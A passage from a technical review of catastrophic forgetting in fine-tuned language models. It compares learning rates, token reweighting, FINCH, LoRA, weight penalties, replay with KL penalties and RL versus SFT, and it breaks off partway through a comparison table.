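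The losses on reading comprehension are harder to explain by answer format. Tang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was correct, so an odd layout should rarely have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. But half of the questions in SQuAD2.0 and FQuAD2.0 have no answer in the passage, and the published score combines both kinds of question. A model trained only on examples that end in a definite answer might fail on the unanswerable questions and read as well as before on the rest. Separate scores would show whether that happened. Scores fell most on CoQA, partly because one coding model, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-14B, dropped by 73.4 points. The other seven models dropped by 28 points on average.

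The fall on the planning test is larger than it looks, because guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions. By the ceiling formula, the parent models could answer about 54% of the questions without guessing and the fine-tuned models about 32%. Some of the fall could again come from failures to give a usable answer.

The three nutrition models account for about two fifths of the total fall, and without them the average fall is 23.7 points. Tang and colleagues trained them on 40,000 meal descriptions in English, with ten passes through the set. Training roughly halved the average error in their estimates of carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy. But the trained models usually estimated nutritional content even when the input had nothing to do with food, and gave "Hello, world!" a carbohydrate value. The model that changed most, a version of Qwen3-8B, recognised input unrelated to food 99.6%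 of the time before training and 10.7% of the time afterwards.

The prompt told the models to point out unrelated input and to reply in the language of the description. The training prompts included these instructions too, but the 40,000 training examples were all English descriptions of meals, so the model never needed them and learned to produce the same kind of reply whatever the input. The researchers detected failures by searching for phrases such as "contributes about", which the prompt suggests for describing each ingredient. This search would have missed replies that invented a meal using different wording, so the true failure rate may be higher.

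### Two cases from law

The legal model that Thede and colleagues tested, mentioned in the previous section, became much less robust across languages while its knowledge score held up. This fits Tang and colleagues' results, in which language was one of the first abilities to decline.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a second case in *HyperRepair*, a paper on repairing fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 narrow datasets using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Their main comparison covers three of the datasets, which involve sorting contract clauses into ten types, recognising what a user wants from a short request, and answering questions that require reasoning over a passage. They measured general ability on 15 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming.

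The repair, a small network that corrects the model's output on general questions, raised the general scores of all six models to an average of 93.4% of their parents' scores. Without it, the models must therefore have lost more than 6.6% of their general score on average, even though their original weights never changed. This average covers all three datasets, so it doesn't show how much the contract training alone lowered the score.

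### Why the estimates differ

Several models appear in both of the larger studies, so the tests can be compared on the same weights. The table shows three of these models.

| Model | Harmon and colleagues: forgetting | Harmon and colleagues: backward transfer | Tang and colleagues: parent, correct and as instructed | Tang and colleagues: fine-tuned, correct and as instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
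| s1.1-32B | 3.9 | 6.2 | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| LIMO 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 | 31.9% | 22.9% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 17.4% | 13.6% |

The last two columns come from MathIF, which adds constraints to mathematics problems, such as a ban on capital letters. They give the share of replies that both solved the problem and met the constraints. All three models gained more than they lost on Harmon and colleagues' questions but became worse at this combined task. Across the mathematics models, average accuracy on the MathIF problems rose from 40.6% to 65.0% after fine-tuning, so the decline came from failing to meet the constraints. In one example, a model found the right remainder for a polynomial division but used capital letters, which were banned.

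How serious that loss is depends on the use. It would be serious for a company whose software reads the model's replies. But it is weak evidence that fine-tuning has weakened a dangerous skill, because a model that ignores a request about format may still know everything it knew before. Tang and colleagues found that when the parent model could read the fine-tuned model's answer, it usually restored the lost behaviour and kept most of the new skill. That is useful to a developer but gives little information about what remains in the fine-tuned weights.

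The studies also calculate loss differently. Tang and colleagues report the fall in the average score, while Harmon and colleagues' main figure counts losses without subtracting gains. If both used net loss, the gap would be wider, since Qwen2.5-Coder's net loss was only about 1 to 4 points.

The breadth of the training data seems to be a better guide to how much a model loses than who trained it. The Qwen team's own coding models lost little, and the large losses in Tang and colleagues' study all came from models that other people had tuned. A parent model's maker can mix some of the original training data back in, which Luo and colleagues point out others usually can't do. But the Qwen team's mathematics models lost a great deal, and LIMO, from an outside team, lost almost nothing on knowledge tests. Both studies found heavy losses in the Nemotron family of coding models, which were trained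 on programming problems alone, and the nutrition models had the narrowest data and the largest falls of all. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because LIMO's data was narrow too. LIMO's dataset was also small, so the training had less opportunity to change the weights.

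## Training choices that make the loss larger or smaller

The task usually determines how broad the training data can be, but developers can change the training settings. Among these, the learning rate has the best-documented effect on forgetting. Training length, the number of weights trained, the choice of parent model and the reuse of earlier training data also matter, and several of them interact with the learning rate.

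### Learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, noticed that many reports of severe forgetting came from runs with a learning rate of 5e-6 (0.000005) or 2e-5, and tried 1e-6. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes, each with a question that needs a calculation (such as a risk score) and a worked solution. To measure general ability, they averaged scores for instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics and programming. They also tried five methods meant to reduce forgetting. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent.

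| Method | What it changes | MedCalc at 1e-6 | General at 1e-6 | MedCalc at 5e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Nothing | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | Counts improbable tokens less | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| FLOW | Counts difficult examples less | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| L2 penalty | Penalises distance from the parent's weights | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
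| Wise-FT | Averages the parent's weights with the fine-tuned ones | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

With plain SFT, the lower learning rate reduced the gain on MedCalc by 2.4 points but preserved 31 more points of general ability than the higher rate. On Gemma3-4B, one of the three models, the lower rate gave better scores on both measures. Plain SFT at the lower rate also did better overall than TALR at the higher rate. TALR, the method Lin and colleagues propose, gained less than a point more on MedCalc but kept 19 points less general ability.

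A lower learning rate preserves more general ability even when models fit the training data equally well. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on assistant conversations, saved copies throughout each run, and compared copies with the same training loss. Those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal representations had also rotated further from the parent model's, and the differences between rates appeared within the first steps of training.

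Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at a single step. As the step gets longer, the representations move in proportion, but the loss falls by less and less for each extra bit of length because the step starts to overshoot. Suppose a step of length s moves the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − 0.25s². A step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.75, so the representations move 1.33 units for each unit of loss reduction. A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0975, so they move 1.03 units for each unit of loss reduction. Many short steps therefore reach the same loss with less disturbance to the rest of the model.

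There is a limit to what a low rate can achieve. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on general loss for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the effective size of each step, which shrinks with the learning rate, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so k₁Δ remains however small the steps are. This is consistent with the paper's experiments, in which low learning rates greatly reduced forgetting but didn't always remove it.

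Lower learning rates also require more training steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports experiments on 6-million-parameter models trained first on English and then on Spanish. Once the learning rate was low, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss and did not reduce forgetting further.

### Hard tokens and rates that follow the loss

Lin and colleagues found that parent models could already predict most tokens in a worked medical solution. The median probability they assigned to the next token was close to 1, even for models that scored poorly on MedCalc. The few hard tokens often carried specialist knowledge, such as the factor for converting a drug dose. Hard tokens produce the largest gradients and, according to Lin and colleagues' analysis, cause most of the forgetting.

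The number of hard tokens affects how high a learning rate is safe. In Lin and colleagues' second dataset, the model judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. A rate of 1e-6 was clearly better than 5e-6 when the training answers included reasoning, but the two did about equally well when the answers contained only the label. In their analysis, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, so an answer with four times as many hard tokens needs steps half as large.

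TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting) reduces the influence of hard tokens directly. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

w = p^(1/τ)

Here p is the probability the model currently gives the token, and τ sets how sharply the weight falls as p decreases. With τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01, although a minimum weight keeps every token in the loss. The formula solves an optimisation problem that favours low-loss tokens but penalises putting all the weight on a few of them. TALR sets τ from the typical loss in the batch and recalculates the weights at every step, so hard tokens count for more as the model learns to predict them.

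At the higher learning rate on MedCalc, TALR raised general ability by 12 points and lowered task performance by less than 2. At the lower rate, it raised general ability by 2.5 points and lowered task performance by 3.3. It is therefore most useful when a developer needs a high learning rate for some other reason.

The weakness of this approach is that hard tokens are sometimes the ones the model most needs to learn. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tests the approach on TOFU, a set of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, which a model could not have learned about in pretraining. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change across four general benchmarks, in points.

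| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Plain SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| Wise-FT | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
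| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The low learning rate and TALR protected general ability, but with them Qwen3-4B learned less than half as much of the new material as it did with plain SFT, and Llama-3-8B learned at best little more than half as much. MedCalc mostly requires arithmetic and reading skills that a model already has, so small changes to the model are enough, but memorising 4,000 new answers takes larger ones.

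FINCH, the method in the last row, keeps every token at full weight and changes the learning rate during the run. It comes from the per-step bound on forgetting mentioned earlier, which in full is:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the current loss on the batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A Taylor expansion shows that one step can change the log-probability of any old answer by at most a constant times η times the length of the gradient, plus a smaller term in the square of that product. The gradient is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's, multiplied by a quantity that the proof assumes is bounded. Pinsker's inequality limits that gap to a multiple of √L, and substituting this limit into the Taylor expansion gives the bound.

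FINCH sets the rate so that the leading term stays constant:

η = η_base / √L

In practice, L is a running average of the loss over recent batches, and the learning rate is capped at 5e-5. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises fourfold. Most developers instead lower the rate as training goes on, after a short warm-up.

Across two models and three tasks (the invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician), plain SFT lost a total of 61.9 points and FINCH lost 3.9. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the invented authors, its score for avoiding common falsehoods fell by 13.9 points under plain SFT and 2.6 under FINCH. FINCH was less effective at keeping the model's stated confidence accurate. The Brier score, which measures error in that confidence, rose by 14.7 points under plain SFT and 9.1 under FINCH.

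Some of FINCH's advantage may come from how the researchers tuned the rival methods. They chose each method's settings by its score on the new task alone, and Joshi and colleagues' two tool-use runs showed that this rule can pick a run with much more forgetting for one extra correct answer. The change in general scores is also an average, so gains on some tests offset losses on others. Llama-3-8B's −1.2 under FINCH includes a fall of 4.2 on one common-sense test and a rise of 2.2 on another. The researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

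### When a bound on forgetting can be trusted

FINCH's bound holds only under its assumptions, including a limit on how far the weights move, and nobody has measured its constants. It also describes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a form of Adam. The bound can justify the shape of a schedule, but a developer can't use it to calculate how much a model will forget during a run.

Su and Zhang built bounds from quantities that a developer can measure before the run. For each protected fact, they did one practice run of 40 steps and recorded the margin of the right answer over the strongest wrong one. They then nudged the weights at various points and replayed the run to see how strongly the margin responded. This gives four numbers. The distance a is how close the margin came to zero in the practice run. V estimates how much the random order of the training examples makes the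 margin vary, and c is the most that one step can change it. R measures how much the fact's response to a nudge changes during the run. The probability of forgetting the fact is then at most:

exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

The formula applies only when R is smaller than a. With a = 2, V = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the bound is about 4% if R is 0.5 and about 19% if R is 1. Assuming that the response never changes means setting R to zero, which gives 0.7% in both cases.

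Su and Zhang compared both versions with how often the models forgot each fact across repeated runs, usually 32, with the examples in a different order each time. They tested 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. The version that sets R to zero understated the forgetting of at least one fact in 14 combinations. Those errors involved 34 facts, all with R at least as large as a. The full version held in all 112 combinations. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the results, so they registered their predictions in advance for 43 of the combinations. The full version held in those 43 too, but the simplified version failed on only three facts, so most of the evidence about where it fails comes from the earlier data.

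First-order bounds are therefore reliable for facts whose response to training changes by less than their margin of safety. When the change is larger, the bound is uninformative, and most such facts survived. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the computation for the replays grows with the square of the run's length. Su and Zhang tested it only on runs of 40 to 80 steps, far shorter than an ordinary fine-tuning run.

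### Length of training

Models usually forget more the longer they are trained. In Rofin and colleagues' runs, general ability fell as the loss on the new data fell, whatever the learning rate.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) was an early attempt to model forgetting with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements that predict a result from quantities such as model size or the amount of training. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with LoRA and found that forgetting increased almost linearly as performance on the new data improved. Forgetting also grew as a power of the number of training steps and of the number of weights trained. These results suggest that stopping early or training fewer weights reduces forgetting only by also reducing learning.

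The number of training steps determines where a model ends up on the line relating forgetting to fine-tuning performance, but later results show that changes to the learning rate or schedule can move the line. Rofin and colleagues got less forgetting at the same training loss by lowering the learning rate, and FINCH got less at the same accuracy by changing the schedule.

Differences in training length can also make a method look better than it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, tested sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. It aims to find weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 51.9% on general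 tests before fine-tuning on reasoning and science questions. Afterwards, it averaged 45.2% with ordinary training and 52.2% with the sharpness-aware method. But each sharpness-aware step needs two gradients, so to equalise the computation, Li and colleagues used one pass through the data for that method and two for ordinary training. Some of the seven-point difference may come from the shorter training.

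Training past the point where the target score stops improving increases forgetting without any benefit. Tang and colleagues' nutrition models, which were trained for ten passes over their narrow data, forgot more than any others in that study. Saving checkpoints during training and testing each one on the new task and a set of older tasks helps find when to stop, and takes little extra compute.

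### Training fewer weights with LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a correction to the parent model's weights. These weights sit in large matrices, and each matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into the output Wx. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where A and B are narrow matrices, and trains only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. LoRA became popular because it needs far less memory than training all the weights.

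LoRA might also cause less forgetting because the correction BAx is zero for any input x with no component along the 8 directions in A. But the directions learned in training are often ones that many inputs share, such as those that affect the style or length of an answer. A correction along one of these affects almost everything the model does, which may be why LoRA can change a model's general behaviour even though it adds so few weights.

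Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics, using either instruction data or raw text. LoRA usually learned less of the new domain, but it kept more of the base model's ability in other domains.

Later results are less consistent. On the invented authors, models trained with LoRA learned almost as much as those trained with plain SFT and forgot somewhat less, but they forgot far more than those trained with FINCH. Training every weight with an L2 penalty caused less forgetting than LoRA on one model and more on the other. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

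Lin and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with plain SFT can mislead because the two Qwen models learned much less of the target task with LoRA. At the higher learning rate, they kept over 20 points more general ability with LoRA than with SFT, but scored only 17% and 24% on MedCalc, compared with 55% and 58% for SFT. LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so these runs probably learned much less than LoRA could have. Gemma3-4B scored 12.41% on general ability with LoRA at both rates, which suggests a fault in the set-up or the answer format.

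LoRA is a sensible choice when memory is limited. A developer who chooses it to protect old abilities should compare it with full fine-tuning at a low learning rate, using settings where both methods improve equally on the new task.

### Model size and spare capacity

Early studies found that larger models forgot more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, three models went through the same two rounds of training, and the second round had these effects:

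| Model | General average (%) | Domain knowledge, MMLU (%) | MMLU questions answered without guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 31.7 → 31.9 | 23.2 → 23.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 51.9 → 45.2 | 40.5 → 31.1 | 21 → 8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61.5 → 52.2 | 48.2 → 28.2 | 31 → 4 |

The last column applies Harmon and colleagues' ceiling formula. TinyLlama forgot nothing because it was already scoring at chance, as were the smallest models in Luo and colleagues' study. A low starting score doesn't explain the difference between the other two models, since the larger one lost a greater share of its knowledge and finished with a lower MMLU score. Li and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so the larger one may have needed a lower learning rate, but they didn't test this.

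Later studies reached the opposite result when they made the starting points more equal or compared finished models. Harmon and colleagues found that the gap between coding models and their general counterparts narrowed steadily as the models got larger. *Forgetting in Language Models* isolates the effect of size by pretraining small models of different sizes to the same loss on English, then training them on Spanish to a common target. The larger models forgot less of their English.

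The proposed explanation is that models forget less when they have spare capacity. Language models can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold perhaps 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and another on 20 tokens per parameter. When they trained both on Spanish and penalised any change in the models' English predictions, the lightly trained model learned Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained one could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

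This matters because many developers now train small models on far more text than they need for a given quality, since small models are cheaper to run. Reaching a given pretraining loss takes the least compute at roughly 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but some released models were trained on up to 60,000. Such a model may score as well as a larger one and still be a worse starting point for specialisation.

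Rofin and colleagues offer another explanation for why longer pretraining leads to more forgetting, an effect that Springer and colleagues named "catastrophic overtraining" in 2025. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. At a high rate, a model can't stay in regions where the loss curves sharply, because its steps overshoot. As the rate falls, it can settle into these regions, where a given change to the weights alters the predictions more, so fine-tuning does more damage.

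Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. The researchers fine-tuned copies saved at different points. Steepness and forgetting both stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when it began to fall. If the main cause were the model using up its capacity as it trained on more text, forgetting should have grown throughout. But the evidence is a correlation in a few models, and SmolLM3 may not have been close enough to its capacity for this to matter. *Forgetting in Language Models* also reports that a higher learning rate during pretraining reduced later forgetting, so steepness and capacity may both contribute, with capacity dominating in the most heavily trained small models.

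### Penalties that hold the weights in place

A developer can also add a term to the training loss that discourages the model from changing. The simplest is the L2 penalty, a multiple of the squared distance between each weight and its value in the parent model. It treats all weights alike, although some matter much more to old abilities than others.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, holds important weights more tightly. The total loss is:

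L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the parent's value for weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight. To estimate it, the developer runs old-task examples through the parent, calculates the gradient of the log-probability of each answer, and averages the square of the gradient's i-th entry. If every Fᵢ is 1, the formula becomes the L2 penalty.

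Suppose a model has two weights, and old tasks depend heavily on the first (F = 10) and very little on the second (F = 0.1). The new task's gradient stays at (0.3, 0.1). With λ = 1, under each penalty, a weight moves until the penalty's gradient cancels the new task's gradient.

| Penalty | Movement of the two weights | Gain on the new task | Estimated rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
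| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.03 and 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Elastic weight consolidation gains about as much on the new domain as ordinary fine-tuning but causes only a small fraction of the forgetting, because it mostly changes weights that old tasks don't need.

This method is harder to use on language models. Calculating F requires data that represents the old abilities, and most developers don't have the pretraining data of the model they start from. The method also stores an extra number for every weight, along with the parent's weights, and it ignores interactions between weights. Much of the evidence for methods of this kind comes from small image-recognition networks. The nearest recent tests on language models used the plain L2 penalty, which roughly halved forgetting on the invented authors in one model and cut it by less than a third in the other, with almost no loss of accuracy.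 On MedCalc at the higher rate, the penalty recovered only about 1 point of general ability.

Wise-FT averages the weights after training instead. Li and colleagues found that it recovered 5.8 of the 6.7 points their 7-billion-parameter model had lost. On the invented authors, however, the averaged models forgot more than models trained with plain SFT, and Llama-3-8B lost 50 points on instruction following. Most of Harmon and colleagues' attempts at averaging, described earlier, also failed. Averaging two working models can produce a poor one, so a developer who tries this needs to test the result as a new model.

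### Replay of old data

Mixing in old material puts the old tasks back into the gradient, so a step that would harm them becomes less attractive. The total loss is:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the parent's on that text. At each position, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the parent's probability and q is the fine-tuned model's. If the parent gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.08. It is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities.

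In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained all of a model's weights on text from one domain at a time, mixing in varying proportions of pretraining data. As little as 1% was enough to stop the model from forgetting the pretraining data.

Developers who lack the original training data can use text generated by the parent model instead. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the parent, sampled text from it, and trained on this text alongside the new data. In one experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. It kept all these skills when trained on text sampled from its earlier self, but without replay it lost each skill as it learned the next. In the 205-million-parameter model, self-generated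 text with a KL penalty protected general ability as well as real pretraining data did.

An instruction-tuned model is harder to sample from because it has learned to answer requests rather than write them. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text that resembled its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper, a discussion of Cinderella and a Python program. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on replay text prevented almost all of the loss, whether the text came from the model itself or from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

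The choice of replay loss mattered more when the replay text was not generated by the model itself. With the OLMo 3 data, the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because it trains the model to imitate whatever text it receives, so unfamiliar text becomes another new task. The KL penalty only penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the text. On self-generated text, the two losses push the model in the same direction on average, but the next-token loss is noisier because it uses one sampled token, while the KL penalty uses all the probabilities.

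Replay also avoids much of the extra training time that a low learning rate requires. On the English and Spanish task, it let the researchers fine-tune at a high rate, and so finish much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise caused. Replay affected forgetting more than model size did. The researchers measured forgetting as lost pretraining, so a model that scores 90% performs as if it had been pretrained on 10% less text. Larger models scored better, but a KL penalty removed most of the forgetting at every size.

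Most of these experiments used models of up to 46 million parameters and a single new task. Only the Verilog test used a model with a billion or more parameters. In an older test of rehearsal, Li and colleagues mixed earlier training data into the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model and recovered 2.9 of 6.7 lost points. That is a much weaker result, although they used ordinary training examples without a KL penalty.

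Replay protects the skills that the replay text covers. Text sampled freely from the parent model covers whatever the parent tends to generate, which may include skills that the developer would rather the specialised model lacked. The developer can filter those skills out of the text, but this only removes their protection, and whether they then fade depends on the rest of the training.

### Choosing a method

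The recommendations below assume that the developer tests the model on both the new task and a set of older abilities. The learning rates come from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and may not suit much larger ones.

| Situation | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The new task mostly uses skills the parent has | Plain SFT at about 1e-6, with enough steps to converge | Slow training, or too little learning if the run is short |
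| The task requires many new facts or a new language | FINCH, or replay with an ordinary rate | FINCH has no tests above 8 billion parameters |
| A low rate takes too long | Replay with a KL penalty and a higher rate | Most of the evidence comes from very small models |
| The original training data is unavailable | Text sampled from the parent, with a KL penalty | It also protects unwanted skills |
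| A high rate is necessary and replay isn't possible | TALR | The model may fail to learn new facts |
| Memory is short | LoRA | Low forgetting may only mean low learning |
| Several parent models score about the same | The larger one, with fewer pretraining tokens per parameter | It costs more to run |
| Forgetting persists despite strong replay | A larger parent | The small model may have no spare capacity |

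## Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning

In several direct comparisons, models trained with RL lost much less of their older ability than models trained with SFT, for a similar gain on the new task. The leading explanation is that RL trains a model on answers it was already fairly likely to give, while SFT trains it on answers from another source. Researchers disagree about whether SFT necessarily causes more forgetting. Recent results suggest that a good part of the gap came from the learning rates used in the early studies.

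### Where the training answers come from

SFT minimises this loss:

L_SFT = − average of ln π(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the supplied answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The usual form of RL minimises a similar loss:

L_RL = − average of A(x, y) ln π(y | x)

Here y is one of the model's own attempts at a prompt, and the advantage A measures how well it scored compared with the others. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt. If 16 of 64 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

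Training data is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, a larger model or an older copy of the same model. An off-policy answer may be correct but one the model would almost never write, and making it probable can take large changes to the weights.

### The comparison on three tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For RL, they gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the parent model. For SFT, they took the mathematics answers from DeepSeek R1, keeping one correct solution from up to 16 attempts per problem, and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. They tested the dozens of trained models on six existing abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

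Among the best RL models, scores on older tasks stayed almost level as the new-task score rose, while among the best SFT models they fell. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss on older ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some older ability at moderate new-task scores but lost it quickly at higher ones. A similar gap appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

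The SFT runs on language models used learning rates of 1e-5 or higher, at least ten times the rate that preserved general ability in Lin and colleagues' tests on models of similar size. The SFT frontier therefore shows the best trade-off among fairly aggressive runs, and a wider search might have moved it.

### Distance from the parent

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one they found was the KL divergence from the parent, averaged over prompts from the new task alone:

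D = average over new-task prompts of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here π₀ is the parent model, π is the fine-tuned model, and D is the same divergence as in the replay penalty. A developer can calculate D without data from the older tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a general model can do.

RL on language models is too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers ran most of their tests on a small image network. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For the even-or-odd task, it answered by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers then trained it further on the digits only and measured how well it still recognised clothes.

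On the image network, a quadratic curve in D explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and the change in internal activations explained 52% to 55%. KL in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), explained 93%, so the experiment is only weak evidence for one direction over the other. In the language models, a quadratic curve in D explained 71%.

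Two fine-tuned models can solve a task equally well even if one has moved much further from the parent model. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the parent gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. A model that spreads its answers over all the even digits stays much closer to the parent than one that almost always answers 0.

| | Parent | Spreads its answers | Almost always names 0 |
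|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.95 |
| Probability of 2, 4, 6 and 8, each | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.01 |
| Probability of each odd digit | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence from the parent | 0 | 0.14 | 2.01 |

For the model that answers "0", the sum is 0.18 ln(0.18/0.95) + 4 × 0.18 ln(0.18/0.01) + 5 × 0.02 ln(0.02/0.002) = −0.30 + 2.08 + 0.23 = 2.01. In one of their SFT conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues labelled every even picture "0", which pushes the network towards giving that answer for all of them. RL gives the same reward for any even digit, so the reward doesn't push the network away from the other four even digits.

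A short derivation gives the nearest perfect solution. Let p be the parent's distribution over answers and P its total probability of answering correctly. Let p_right be the parent's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. For any distribution q that is always right:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_right) − ln P

KL(q ‖ p_right) is zero only if q equals p_right, so the nearest perfect solution keeps the parent's own right answers in their existing proportions. Its distance from the parent is −ln P, where P is the probability that the parent is right. That distance is 0.11 if the parent is right 90% of the time and 4.6 if it is right 1% of the time, so any method must move the model far from the parent to reach perfect accuracy on a task that the parent almost never solves.

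When answers are scored only as right or wrong, each RL update moves the model towards the correct answers it already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this process ends at the perfect solution nearest the parent model, though they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also measures distance as KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas their best predictor of forgetting is the reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π).

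### Tests of the KL explanation

If distance from the parent determines forgetting, SFT should do as well as RL when its training answers lie close to the parent. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the image network. For every picture, they calculated the labels that solve the task with the smallest KL divergence from the parent. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot less than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network on both digits and clothes. Two arbitrary sets of correct labels gave different SFT trade-offs, but both fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL.

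RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do. To separate this effect from the effect of where the answers come from, an experiment compared four methods of training the language model on chemistry. In one method, 1–0 Reinforce, the model samples its own answers and trains only on the right ones. In another, SimPO, it learns to prefer right answers over wrong ones, none of which it generated itself.

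| Method | Source of the answers | Trains against wrong answers | Forgetting for a given gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own current attempts | Yes | Low |
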